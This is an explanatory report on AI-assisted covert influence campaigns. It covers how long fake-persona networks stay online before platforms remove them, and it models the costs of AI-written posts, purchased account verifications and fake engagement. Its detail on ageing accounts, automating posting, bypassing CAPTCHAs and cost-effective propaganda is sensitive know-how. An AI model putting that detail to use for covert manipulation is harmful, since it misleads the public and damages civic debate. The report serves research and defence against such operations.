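# Generation Speed and Takedown Delay: How Long AI-Assisted Influence Campaigns Stay Online

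## What counts as a synthetic influence campaign, and what does takedown latency measure?

A synthetic influence campaign is a covert attempt to sway opinion that uses AI to make some or all of its text, images, video or personas. Takedown latency is the time from the campaign's first activity to the day the platform removes it.

On 23 June 2025, while Israel was still bombing Tehran's Evin Prison, an X account posted an AI-generated video of the strikes, which several international news outlets republished as real. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) traced the account to a network of more than 50 fake personas urging Iranians to revolt. They gave X the list of accounts on 30 September, 99 days after the video appeared. When they published two days later, X had not replied and the network was still active.

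The case is better evidence about removal than about generation speed. The video went up at 12:05 Tehran time, during strikes that lasted from about 11:17 to 12:18. Fittarelli and colleagues think it more likely that the operators knew of the strikes beforehand and had the footage ready than that they made it after the strikes began.

### A rule about behaviour

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) for covert networks, and much of the industry has adopted it. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines CIB as a network of accounts that work together to mislead people by using false identities. Meta's security page adds that the goal is to manipulate public debate for strategic ends, and that fake accounts are central to the operation. The definition doesn't require false posts, foreign operators or AI. In practice, though,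 CIB and synthetic campaigns now overlap heavily. Meta identified some generative AI in every CIB network it described in August 2026, from profile photos to automated production of text and video.

The rule dates from July 2018. Before the 2016 US election, according to François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team in charge of stopping them. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts on Facebook, Twitter and elsewhere, took advantage of that. In April 2017 three members of Facebook's security team published a white paper that widened the team's job from hacking, spam and financial scams to subtler attempts to manipulate civic discourse. A year later Facebook removed a batch of the Agency's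 accounts purely because of who controlled them. The behavioural rule followed three months after that. (Facebook had considered "coordinated inauthentic activity", but preferred not to have a policy with the initials CIA.)

Defining a campaign by its behaviour avoids problems with rules about content or actors. A rule about content is hard to apply because a covert post often looks like anyone else's. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, points out that foreign operators usually exploit real grievances and existing political divisions, so a ban on what they post would also affect people who sincerely hold the same views. A rule about actors requires the platform to work out who the actor is, which Twitter found hard. In 2019 it corrected an earlier disclosure that had blamed Russia for 228 accounts, which it now connected more confidently with Venezuela.

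Behavioural signals, meaning evidence from timing, logins, devices and links between accounts, avoid both difficulties, at least in principle. In the network behind the Evin video, for example, about half of the accounts had registered with addresses at the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came through X's desktop site, which is unusual because most people use X on their phones, and posting rose and fell with the Middle Eastern working day. An investigator can see all of this without deciding whether any video is fake.

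Spammers and scammers also run fake accounts in bulk, but they differ from covert influence campaigns mostly in purpose, because they want money or clicks. Meta reports them in a separate chapter, which describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated bait to find targets for gift-card fraud. A state broadcaster that posts under its own name also falls outside CIB, however slanted its coverage, because it isn't hiding who it is.

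Some cases are hard to classify using these distinctions. In early 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, alleged that the Chinese government floods the platform with pornographic advertising during political unrest to bury the news. *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (The Strategist, 2026) reports that Bier put the pool of accounts at 5 to 10 million. If he is right, the advertising is spam used for censorship, but X has published no data or method that would let anyone check. The use of AI does not settle how to classify a case either. The X account @TelAviv_Tehran openly states that its reporter "Sarina" is AI-generated, but its connection to the Evin network, which Fittarelli and colleagues infer with medium confidence, may be secret.

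### The life of a network

Operators create or acquire accounts, let them age, and then publish the first campaign post. Eventually someone notices the campaign, the platform removes the network, and the platform or an outside researcher tells the public. The operators often come back with new accounts, which is called reconstitution. Each of these events has its own date, and much of the confusion about how long campaigns last comes from mixing up the dates.

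Accounts can exist for years before a campaign begins. Of the 53 accounts that Fittarelli and colleagues list in the Evin network, 52 date from 2023. Yet 99.5% of the posts came after the start of January 2025, and the few earlier ones were all reposts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan and believes someone was probably ageing them for later use.

Accounts can be active during the waiting period. Euronews (2026) describes accounts with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard that posed as Scottish and Irish people and spent months building a following before they switched to pro-Iranian messages. Russian operators who targeted Hungary's 2026 election posted legitimate news on some of their Facebook Pages months ahead, then renamed those Pages all at once just before the launch. An account's first post can therefore come long before its first campaign post, and researchers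 need to specify which one a latency figure uses.

Takedown latency runs from the start of the campaign rather than the creation of the account, as a Polish case shows. On 13 December 2025 a TikTok account took the name "Prawilne_Polki" and began posting AI-generated videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the European Union. It was gone by 30 December, according to *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit* (Galka Reczko, 2025). *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reported that TikTok acted after numerous complaints from users. The account had existed since May 2023, when it posted in English about other things, and whoever opened it may have had nothing to do with Polexit. It was about two years and seven months old when it disappeared, but the campaign had lasted at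 most 17 days, and that is the takedown latency. In that time the campaign drew about 200,000 views, by one web developer's calculation.

Takedown latency divides into two parts:

takedown latency = detection delay + response delay

Detection delay runs from the start of the activity until the platform finds it or is told about it, and response delay runs from then until removal. The Evin network started posting in earnest on 19 January 2025, and X received the researchers' notice 254 days later. The detection delay was therefore at most 254 days, since X may have found the accounts earlier and done nothing. The response delay had not ended by publication.

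Other response delays are much shorter. On 2 February 2026, *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described a network of AI-assisted X accounts, very likely from China, whose operators posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. According to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), the Australian news site Crikey covered the findings and, a day after its first story, reported that X had suspended the 130-account network. One day may slightly understate X's response time, because Crikey had put questions to X and the company could have known about the accounts before the story ran.

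An AI company's ban differs from a platform takedown because it cuts operators off from one text generator but leaves their posts online. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, announced that the company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts likely originating from China. Nearly three months later, X announced action against what DiResta considers partly the same network. That interval may overstate X's response time, because the removals may have come before the announcement.

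| Kind of source | Where its clock starts | Where its clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Platform threat report | Usually missing; sometimes the creation of accounts or Pages | Removal of the network, often with no exact date |
| Outside investigation | Earliest campaign post that the researchers can find | Notice to the platform, or publication |
| News story | The reporter's questions, or the first story | Suspension of the accounts |
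| AI company's report | Misuse of the company's own model | Ban on the company's own service |
| Planted test | The moment the researchers start the activity | Removal, or the end of the test |

The gap in the top row is serious. The nine shorter case studies in Meta's August 2026 chapter on CIB list accounts, followers and often advertising spend, but give no date of first activity, so nobody can compute a latency from them.

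A platform can remove an account or advertisement within a day while the operation behind it stays active for years. The 130 accounts that X suspended in February 2026, a day after a news story, resembled an earlier network of at least 5,000 that the security company CyberCX had exposed in August 2024 in its report *Green Cicada Network* (2024). If the same people ran both, the operation had lasted at least a year and a half. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, is a more extreme example. Meta's automated systems block its advertisements "typically before anyone sees them", yet the campaign keeps returning. It went quiet in late January 2026, reappeared in March with Hungary as a new target, and by late May was targeting France and Germany again.

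### Posts, accounts and survival curves

"Takedown" can refer to the removal of a post, an account or a whole network. After a post is deleted, the account can publish another. After an account is suspended, others in its network can keep spreading the same material. At least seven accounts in the Evin network, for example, reposted one doctored protest video. Meta therefore tries to remove a whole network at once. Even then, the staff and their methods remain, and sometimes a few accounts do too. One Iranian operation that targeted Azerbaijan kept accounts in reserve in case of such a takedown.

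The three levels give different numbers for the same takedown. Suppose a network posts at a steady rate for 200 days and the platform then deletes everything at once. The platform could truthfully report a latency of 200 days for the network, 100 days for the average post, or a few hours for posts from the final morning.

A survival curve is a way to describe a whole population of posts or accounts instead of picking one number. It gives S(t), the share still online after a time t. It starts at 1 and falls as the platform removes things. The simplest model assumes that the chance of removal per day never changes, however old the item is, and this leads to an exponential curve:

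S(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the mean lifetime, the average time an item stays online. With τ = 30 days, 37% of items are still online after 30 days, 14% after 60 and 5% after 90. Half are gone by about day 21. Each day, the platform removes about 3.3% of the remaining items.

Many people are surprised that more than a third of items outlast the average lifetime. The average is not a deadline, because it combines many items that disappear early with others that last much longer and raise the mean.

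The exponential model is convenient but often wrong. The network in the example above, with its steady posting and single purge, gives a straight line instead of a curve. A more worrying case is a filter that catches most fakes quickly but misses a few, because those few can stay online far longer than the model predicts. Suppose 90% of accounts have a mean lifetime of one day and the other 10% have a mean of 291 days. The overall mean is again 30 days, but only 9% of accounts are still online after 30 days, and about 3% survive for a full year. Under the exponential model, practically none would last a year. Reporting only the mean lifetime can therefore hide the accounts that matter most. Measured lifetimes of real networks are scarce, so the shape of the curve is usually a guess.

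### Missing networks and missing beginnings

Takedown datasets include only networks that someone found, so they leave out the most successful evaders. Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah (2020), in *Hoodwinked*, reviewed the 78 networks that Facebook removed for CIB between July 2018 and July 2020. Outside tips prompted or helped 29 of those removals, although outsiders had almost no access to Facebook's data, which suggests that the company's own monitoring was missing a good deal. They also warn that Facebook may be "finding what it looks for", since Russia and Iran top the list of origins but may also get the most scrutiny. These omissions probably make average latency look too short, because networks that escape notice stay online.

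A platform may find a network without publicly disclosing it. François and douek note that regular reports lead readers to assume that no disclosure means no campaign. In 2021, Twitter's public archive went about eight months without an update while its staff continued to tackle such operations. The archive also included only campaigns that Twitter could reliably tie to a state. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3. Those totals reflect differences in definitions and reporting habits as well as in the amount of abuse.

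The same problem is worse when comparing how long AI-era and older campaigns last. A campaign that began in January 2026 and was removed by the end of June must have lasted less than six months, while one that began on the same day and is still running appears in no list of removals. The newest campaigns, which also use the most AI, will therefore tend to look short-lived whatever the platforms do. The usual statistical remedy is to include campaigns that are still running and record a minimum lifetime for each. The Evin network, for example, would be recorded as lasting "at least 256 days" as of the date of publication.

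Start dates are unreliable too. Researchers can date a network only from the earliest activity they can still see and connect to it, and operators can delete old posts or rename accounts. The investigation of the Evin network began with 37 accounts and ended with 53, and any account added along the way could have moved the start date earlier. Missing early activity makes measured latency too short, as does missing a whole network. Using account creation dates instead tends to make it too long, most obviously with hijacked accounts. The Australian cluster of the February 2026 network included 27 accounts that had belonged to real people for years before they were hijacked.

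Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the activity themselves. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has run such tests since 2019. It buys fake engagement for its own test posts and measures how much of it the platforms detect and remove. It therefore knows when the activity started and can count what the platforms missed. These tests are less realistic, however, because purchased likes on a non-political post are very different from a long-running network of fake Iranian personas.

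## What does it cost, and how long does it take, to produce a campaign with AI?

A short post written by AI costs roughly 1 to 20 cents to produce, depending mostly on whether the operator pays someone to check it. AI writes it in seconds. A picture adds less than a cent, and a short video adds a few cents. New accounts cost cents each, but AI has not made them cheaper, and an account that looks established still takes months to build.

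### Publishing with nobody at the keyboard

In autumn 2025, alongside its usual tests with purchased engagement, NATO StratCom COE tried to publish posts entirely by software (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Staff described the posts they wanted in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text. An image generator added pictures of an invented character who looked the same from post to post, and another tool turned pictures into short videos. Commercial scheduling software then published the posts and logged the results in the spreadsheet. Once set up, the system ran without human intervention on all seven platforms in the experiment: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte.

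For €10, the centre could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by then, so the text was not the best available either.

The test showed that the whole chain can run without a person, but it was an easy case because the posts were non-political and people still chose each post's topic. The centre also bought the engagement itself, so the test doesn't show whether real readers would have found the posts convincing.

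Covert operators have automated parts of the same chain. Meta's August 2026 threat report describes three trends, one of which is that a fake person can now be synthetic in every medium. A Russian network gave its invented people AI-generated profile photos and videos showing the same faces, plus a backstory of biographies, research articles and graphics.

Operators have also begun to connect AI models directly to their posting software. A commercial operation in Israel, which Meta thinks worked for several clients, ran clusters of automated accounts that used an AI service to write comments suited to each post. The comments boosted the operation's main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child".

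AI-generated video has also become usable. Networks from Russia and Iran, and companies that sell influence campaigns, used it for talking heads, animations and advertisements. A Russian network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 election made videos whose characters matched its fake profile photos, which would once have taken a lot of manual work. Forensic analysis could still identify most of the AI videos that Meta reviewed. A Pakistani network described in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also used AI to choose its targets.

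Meta thinks that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent campaigns from being fully automated. Among the hostile operators it had caught, it had not yet seen extensive use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

### What a post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built the first formal model of what AI-written text saves a propagandist. It covers short posts and leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution. Take a worker who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour. Each post then costs

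w/L

Propaganda offices don't publish their payrolls, so Musser relied on journalists' reports about Russian operations. Job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022, a similar operation called Cyber Front Z offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Agency's Twitter staff had to write only five or six tweets an hour. Across the full ranges of pay and output, a post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected cost of $0.44.

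Musser draws wages and output independently, so a well-paid worker from 2014 can be paired with the quota from 2022. If each office keeps its own wages and quotas, Cyber Front Z paid about 6 to 14 cents per comment and the Agency paid about 46 cents to $1.91 per tweet, so the 44-cent average falls outside both ranges.

With AI, the worker stops writing posts and reviews them instead, approving some and discarding the rest. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

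(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Here α (alpha) is how many times faster the worker can prompt for and review a post than write one, so the wage for prompting and reviewing one post is w/(αL). IC is the inference cost, the cost of running the AI model to produce one post. The symbol p is the share of posts that the operator can use, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for the rejects. If half the posts are unusable, the worker has to review two for every one that goes out.

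Suppose that writing a post by hand costs $0.44 in wages (w/L), reviewing an AI-written post is five times as fast (α = 5), half of the AI's posts are usable (p = 0.5), and each one costs $0.01 to generate (IC). Each review then costs $0.44/5 = $0.088 in wages, and generating the post brings the total to $0.098. Since only half the posts are usable, each usable post costs $0.098/0.5 = $0.196, or about 20 cents instead of 44.

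AI also makes the work faster. Someone who used to write 15 posts an hour can now review 75 AI-written posts in that time and publish about half of them. A campaign of 10,000 posts would take about 270 hours of work instead of 670.

An AI model can save a campaign money even if many of its posts are unusable. When inference is cheap, it saves money if roughly α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a worker reviews posts than writes them and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. A worker who reviews five times as fast as they write therefore needs only a little over a fifth of the posts to be usable. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the other inputs and found that AI starts to save money at p = 0.25 on average, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.51. At p = 0.75, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

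Campaigns of 10 million posts do exist. Judging by the size of the files that Twitter released, Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. (Many of the Saudi ones were automated quotations from the Quran, which no one had to be paid to write.)

Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α. Musser's range of 2 to 10 comes from studies of programmers with AI assistants, and checking code is not much like checking tweets. The formula also ignores quality. Workers with a quota tend to paste the same text repeatedly, and investigators look for that repetition, whereas an AI model can reword the text every time at almost no cost.

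### The reviewer costs more than the tokens

In the worked case, wages make up 90% of the cost of a post. Changing one thing at a time gives an idea of where the remaining savings are. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge.)

| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes them | $0.44 |
| AI writes, a person reviews, half are usable | $0.20 |
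| AI writes with free tokens, a person reviews, half are usable | $0.18 |
| AI writes, a person reviews, all are usable | $0.10 |
| AI writes, nobody reviews, half are usable | $0.02 |

Free tokens would save two cents. Removing the reviewer would save almost 18 cents, but the unusable posts would then be published too.

Assuming free tokens is also the simplest way to update the estimate to 2026. Musser's inference costs come from 2023, when OpenAI charged a quarter of a cent for 40 GPT-4 tokens, about the length of a tweet, and its competitor Cohere charged much less. The range goes up to 2.4 cents to allow for operators who run their own equipment. Prices in 2026 vary greatly between AI models, but even with free tokens, a reviewed post would still cost about 18 cents. An inference cost of 2.4 cents would raise that only to 22 cents.

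Wages make up a smaller share of the cost where they are very low. If a handwritten comment costs ten cents, about what Cyber Front Z paid, wages are two-thirds of the cost of a reviewed post instead of 90%.

In 2026, p depends partly on whether an AI model will help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The share of responses that repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's three models fell between 44% and 54%. Mistral's models made the claims more harmful in about two-thirds of their responses, for example by inventing details, which an operator might welcome or might have to edit out.

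Using these rates for p in the worked case gives a cost per post of $1.09 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.11 with Ministral 14B. These figures are rough. A model that complies can still write a useless post, and $1.09 is too high because a reviewer can discard a refusal in about a second. An operator who keeps getting refusals will switch to a model that refuses less often, which is also why Musser expects monitoring commercial AI services to achieve little once open models are nearly as good.

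An operator can have a second AI model review the text instead of paying a person to do it. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested this on ordinary computers. Four small models replied to Reddit debates in the voices of eight invented people, whose politics ranged from far left to far right. The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. One of them, Qwen3, then graded all the replies, including its own, and gave them an average of about 4 out of 5 for staying in character.

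No human checked the grades, so it's hard to know how good the replies were. Each was supposed to be about 300 characters long, but when the models replied directly to an opening post, only 3% to 25% of replies came within 20% of that length. The method would still be cheap. In the worked case, a usable post costs about four cents if checking a post costs as much as generating it and half the posts fail.

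At least one real operation seems to publish with very little checking. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) analyses CopyCop, a network of news-style websites that spreads stories for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. The sites publish press material rewritten by AI, most likely by models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The evidence includes repeated wording and leaked prompts (instructions to the AI model left in the published text). A human editor would presumably have caught the prompts.

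Setting up an automated system need not cost much either. If it costs FC dollars, it pays for itself after FC/(w/L − IC) posts. Adapting an existing open model for $600, one of Musser's examples, would pay off after about 1,400 posts. Training a new model for $4.6 million, an estimate of what OpenAI's GPT-3 cost, would take 10.7 million posts to pay off, and there seems to be little reason to do so when capable models are free to download.

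Without a reviewer, inference is nearly the whole cost of a post, and an AI agent that runs its own account uses more than the 40 tokens in Musser's estimate. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns on an artificial social network where AI agents played both the operators and the public. An operator calls the AI model once to choose an action and a second time if the action requires writing text. A manager agent follows the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. The largest run had 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians, all using Google's open model Gemma 4 31B.

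Olejnik and colleagues show that one open model can play thousands of coordinated accounts, but they don't report what a run cost or how many posts the operators wrote per hour. In their main runs, 1,000 operators shifted the average attitudes of 10,000 civilians by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with runs without operators. A language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into changes of attitude. The researchers stress that the resulting figures are not estimates of real persuasion.

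### What an account costs

An operator also needs accounts to post from. According to Musser, maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

Most platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number with a code sent by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these confirmations in bulk, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) studied a year of their prices. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), run by the same team, now publishes the prices daily for more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects price and stock data from several large vendors and gives more weight to offers with more stock. These are asking prices, so a huge stock of unwanted numbers could pull the average down.

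Prices vary most by country. In the year to July 2025, verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID requirements.

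Prices also differ by platform. The table shows the Cambridge averages alongside the prices of finished accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found on three markets in 2025.

| Platform | One text-message verification (University of Cambridge) | One fake account (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 |
| YouTube | – | €0.067 |
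| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 |
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 |
| Bluesky | – | €0.116 |
| VKontakte | – | €0.715 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | – |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | – |

A finished Instagram account costs less than a tenth as much as the verification it supposedly needs. This may be because the two teams looked at different sellers and probably at goods of different quality. Some sellers may also register accounts with only an email address. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) attributes much of the supply of fake accounts to email providers' weak fraud checks, and reports that the markets reselling these accounts were still expanding in August 2026.

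Higher account prices may partly reflect better defences, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest, and their own attempt to register accounts automatically fits this well. Their software could open accounts on Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok, the four platforms with the cheapest accounts in the table. Instagram and X usually demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software, but a paid service could solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. VKontakte, where accounts are by far the most expensive, lets new users register only through its phone app, and the researchers couldn't automate this within the test.

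Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tested verifications for fake American Facebook accounts, 21% worked with one big vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the gap comes from the kind of phone number used. Virtual numbers are cheap and easy to buy by the thousand, but many platforms now recognise and block them. A number from a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. The success rate plays the same role here as p does in the cost of a post. If the buyer also pays for failures, verifications that cost $0.08 per attempt and work 21% of the time cost an average of $0.38 per success.

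The Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs numbers from the target country, whereas a Facebook account can be registered anywhere. This makes influence campaigns a plausible cause of the increases, although the buyers can't be identified from price data. A 15% increase on $1.02 is about 15 cents, which won't deter many governments.

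Text and video have become cheaper, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that account prices rose across all platforms between 2024 and 2025, most of all on VKontakte. The price of the cheapest verifications rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, stayed the same for TikTok, and fell for X and VKontakte. These prices are all still low, but accounts now make up a larger share of a campaign's cost. A ten-cent verification costs half as much as a post that a person reviews, and as much as ten unreviewed posts.

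Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A new account has no history and no followers, which is why Iranian operators spent months building up their Scottish and Irish personas before using them. AI can write filler posts while an account ages, but it can't make the account older than it is. Whoever is storing hundreds of thousands of dormant accounts in Pakistan may be hoping to sell them to buyers who don't want to wait.

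Operators can also recruit volunteers to post AI-written messages from their own accounts, which *Puppets or partners?* (2026) calls "cyborg propaganda." According to the paper, recruiting people costs more than running a bot farm, even though the messages cost almost nothing. In return, the operator gets genuine accounts and less legal risk.

### Buying attention

Operators can also pay to make a post look popular. In 2025, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. In an earlier edition of the NATO tests, which COTSI cites, the same amount bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments in 2022–23. The two view counts are not strictly comparable, because the newer one is for X alone.

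Fake engagement as a whole has not become steadily cheaper. The NATO centre tracks the price of a fixed basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. Between 2024 and 2025, the basket became clearly more expensive on X, even though views became cheaper, and slightly more expensive on YouTube and Instagram. It became cheaper on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. These prices don't measure how much of the engagement remains in the following weeks.

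The sellers appear to be fairly small businesses. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined a cryptocurrency address belonging to one Russian provider and found 681 payments totaling about $265,000 over 26 months, an average of roughly $390 each. The provider probably uses other addresses, so its total income may be much higher.

Advertising costs more than buying fake views, but the platform then shows the post to people. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran advertisements from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views for €130, or about 63 cents per thousand, which is ten times the price of fake views on X. Accounts that are ready to run advertisements also cost far more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube.

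Two networks in Meta's August 2026 report differed widely in how much they spent on advertising and how many accounts they ran. One, which operated from France and Spain and probably worked for Russian clients, had 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts, and seems to have bought some of its profiles from account farms. It spent about $21,400 on advertising, which would have paid for more than 100,000 reviewed posts at 20 cents each. Its Pages had about 184,200 followers. The Israeli operation with the AI-written comments spent only about $100 on advertising but ran 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram profiles, though some may have been its own bots.

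## How long do covert networks last before platforms remove them?

Covert networks with a known start date have mostly lasted between a few months and four years. The sample is small, though, because platforms seldom say when a network became active.

Meta's Q1 2025 (2025), Q2/Q3 2025 (2025), H1 2026 (2026) and H2 2026 (2026) *Adversarial Threat Reports* cover 28 networks in total. Only four have a start date, all in the H1 2026 report, which came out in March. None has an exact removal date. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives the month of removal for each of its 91 entries but no start dates.

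TikTok seems more forthcoming. TikTok (2025) refers to monthly disclosures of covert operations, and NATO StratCom COE singled out the company for publishing detailed information about them. South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* describes one case, involving three networks aimed at the country's May 2025 election.

### X's announcements of 2026

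On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reported that about 200 of them had posted about AI data centres, electricity prices and the strain on the grid, with images the operators probably made with ChatGPT. A day later, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what X would do about the accounts. DiResta reads the announcement as vaguely implying that X had taken them down.

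X didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. As DiResta points out, the 200 could have been a dedicated campaign against data centres or just one theme in a much larger spam operation.

The second announcement came on 14 October, three weeks before the US midterm elections. As Sunil reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026), X had suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, and said it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations". X did not break the total down by country, and the coverage does not include the dates when the accounts started posting.

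The company used to publish more. In August 2019, when it was still called Twitter, it named 936 accounts as the core of a Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests. It also suspended a spam network of about 200,000 accounts, which it said had not yet become "substantially active", as Zhang recalls in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (2026). In October 2022 it gave outside researchers 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks. Anyone with those files could look up each network's earliest surviving tweet, which is impossible with only a total of 13,000.

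### The lifetimes

The table includes every network whose lifetime we can estimate from these sources, even roughly, and some of the others. A blank cell means the source gives no date, doesn't explain how the network was discovered, or doesn't mention AI.

| Origin and target | First known activity | Removal | Lifetime | Who found it | AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran → Azerbaijan | 2022 | Q4 2025 | 2¾ to 4 years | | | Meta, March 2026 |
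| Iran → US, Iraq | 2024, on X | Q4 2025 | 9 to 24 months, counted from X | Automated systems, Meta's investigators | Profile photos | Meta, March 2026 |
| Russia (Ruposters) → about 20 countries | Early 2025 | Q4 2025 | 6 to 12 months | | | Meta, March 2026 |
| Russia → sub-Saharan Africa | August 2025 | Q4 2025 | 1 to 5 months | | Branding, campaign material | Meta, March 2026 |
| Pakistan's military → Pakistan | | Q4 2025 | | Tip from another company | Text, video, choice of targets | Meta, March 2026 |
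| China → Taiwan | | Q4 2025 | | | | Meta, March 2026 |
| Iran → Azerbaijan, Turkey | Summer 2024 (inferred) | Q1 2025 | Probably over 4 months | Tip from Google | | Meta, May 2025 |
| China → Myanmar, Taiwan, Japan | | Q1 2025 | | Meta's investigators | Profile photos | Meta, May 2025 |
| Romania → Romania | | Q1 2025 | | Meta's investigators | | Meta, May 2025 |
| Russia → Africa, through local freelancers | | Q2 or Q3 2025 | | Meta's investigators | | Meta, December 2025 |
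| India → India | | Q2 or Q3 2025 | | Meta's investigators | Photos, biographies, posts | Meta, December 2025 |
| Russia → Hungary | | Before the April 2026 election | | Meta's investigators | Articles | Meta, August 2026 |
| Russia (fake think tank) → France, other Western countries | | First half of 2026 | | Tip from OpenAI | Photos, video, biographies | Meta, August 2026 |
| Israel → eight countries | | First half of 2026 | | Meta's investigators | Comments | Meta, August 2026 |
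| Russia (Doppelganger) → France, Germany, Hungary | 2022 | Repeated | Over 3 years so far | Automated systems | Unspecified | Meta, August 2026 |
| China → audiences for US foreign affairs, on YouTube | | Every month of Q1 2026 | | | | Google |
| China → OpenAI's reputation, on X | Late 2025 | By June 2026 | 9 months at most | X | None from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Three networks → Philippines, on TikTok | | Around May 2025 | | | | South China Morning Post |
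| China → US and unknown, on X | | | | X | Images, probably | Axios, Engadget |
| Iran, China, Russia → US, on X | | By 14 October 2026 | | X | | Sunil |

Thirteen of the 20 rows have no start date. Neither do the other 14 Meta networks, which the table leaves out.

Two of the start dates are inferred from indirect evidence. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan and Turkey posted about the Paris Olympics, so it was presumably active in the summer of 2024. The accounts that attacked OpenAI's reputation falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI noticed that a group of these accounts were all created in late 2025, and that X had apparently suspended the whole group by the time OpenAI published its findings in June.

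Most of the lifetimes are wide ranges because Meta gives only the quarter of removal. The Russian network in Africa began in August 2025 and was removed between October and December, so it lasted between one and five months. Earlier removals are easier to date. Meta's archive (2024) shows that the company announced most removals individually in 2018 and 2019, monthly from early 2020 to early 2022, and quarterly after that. In December 2025 it switched to two reports a year, which makes removals harder to date. Meta said the change would allow deeper analysis.

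Google's monthly counts have the opposite problem: good removal dates but nothing about age. Google removed 2,254 YouTube channels from one long-running Chinese network in January 2026, 2,602 in February and 1,096 in March, or about 2,000 a month. If the network replaces channels as fast as Google removes them, the number online at any time is

channels online = removals per month × τ

where τ is the mean lifetime in months. If the average channel lasts a week, about 460 are online at once. If it lasts six months, about 12,000 are. The same removal figures fit both, and they describe very different situations.

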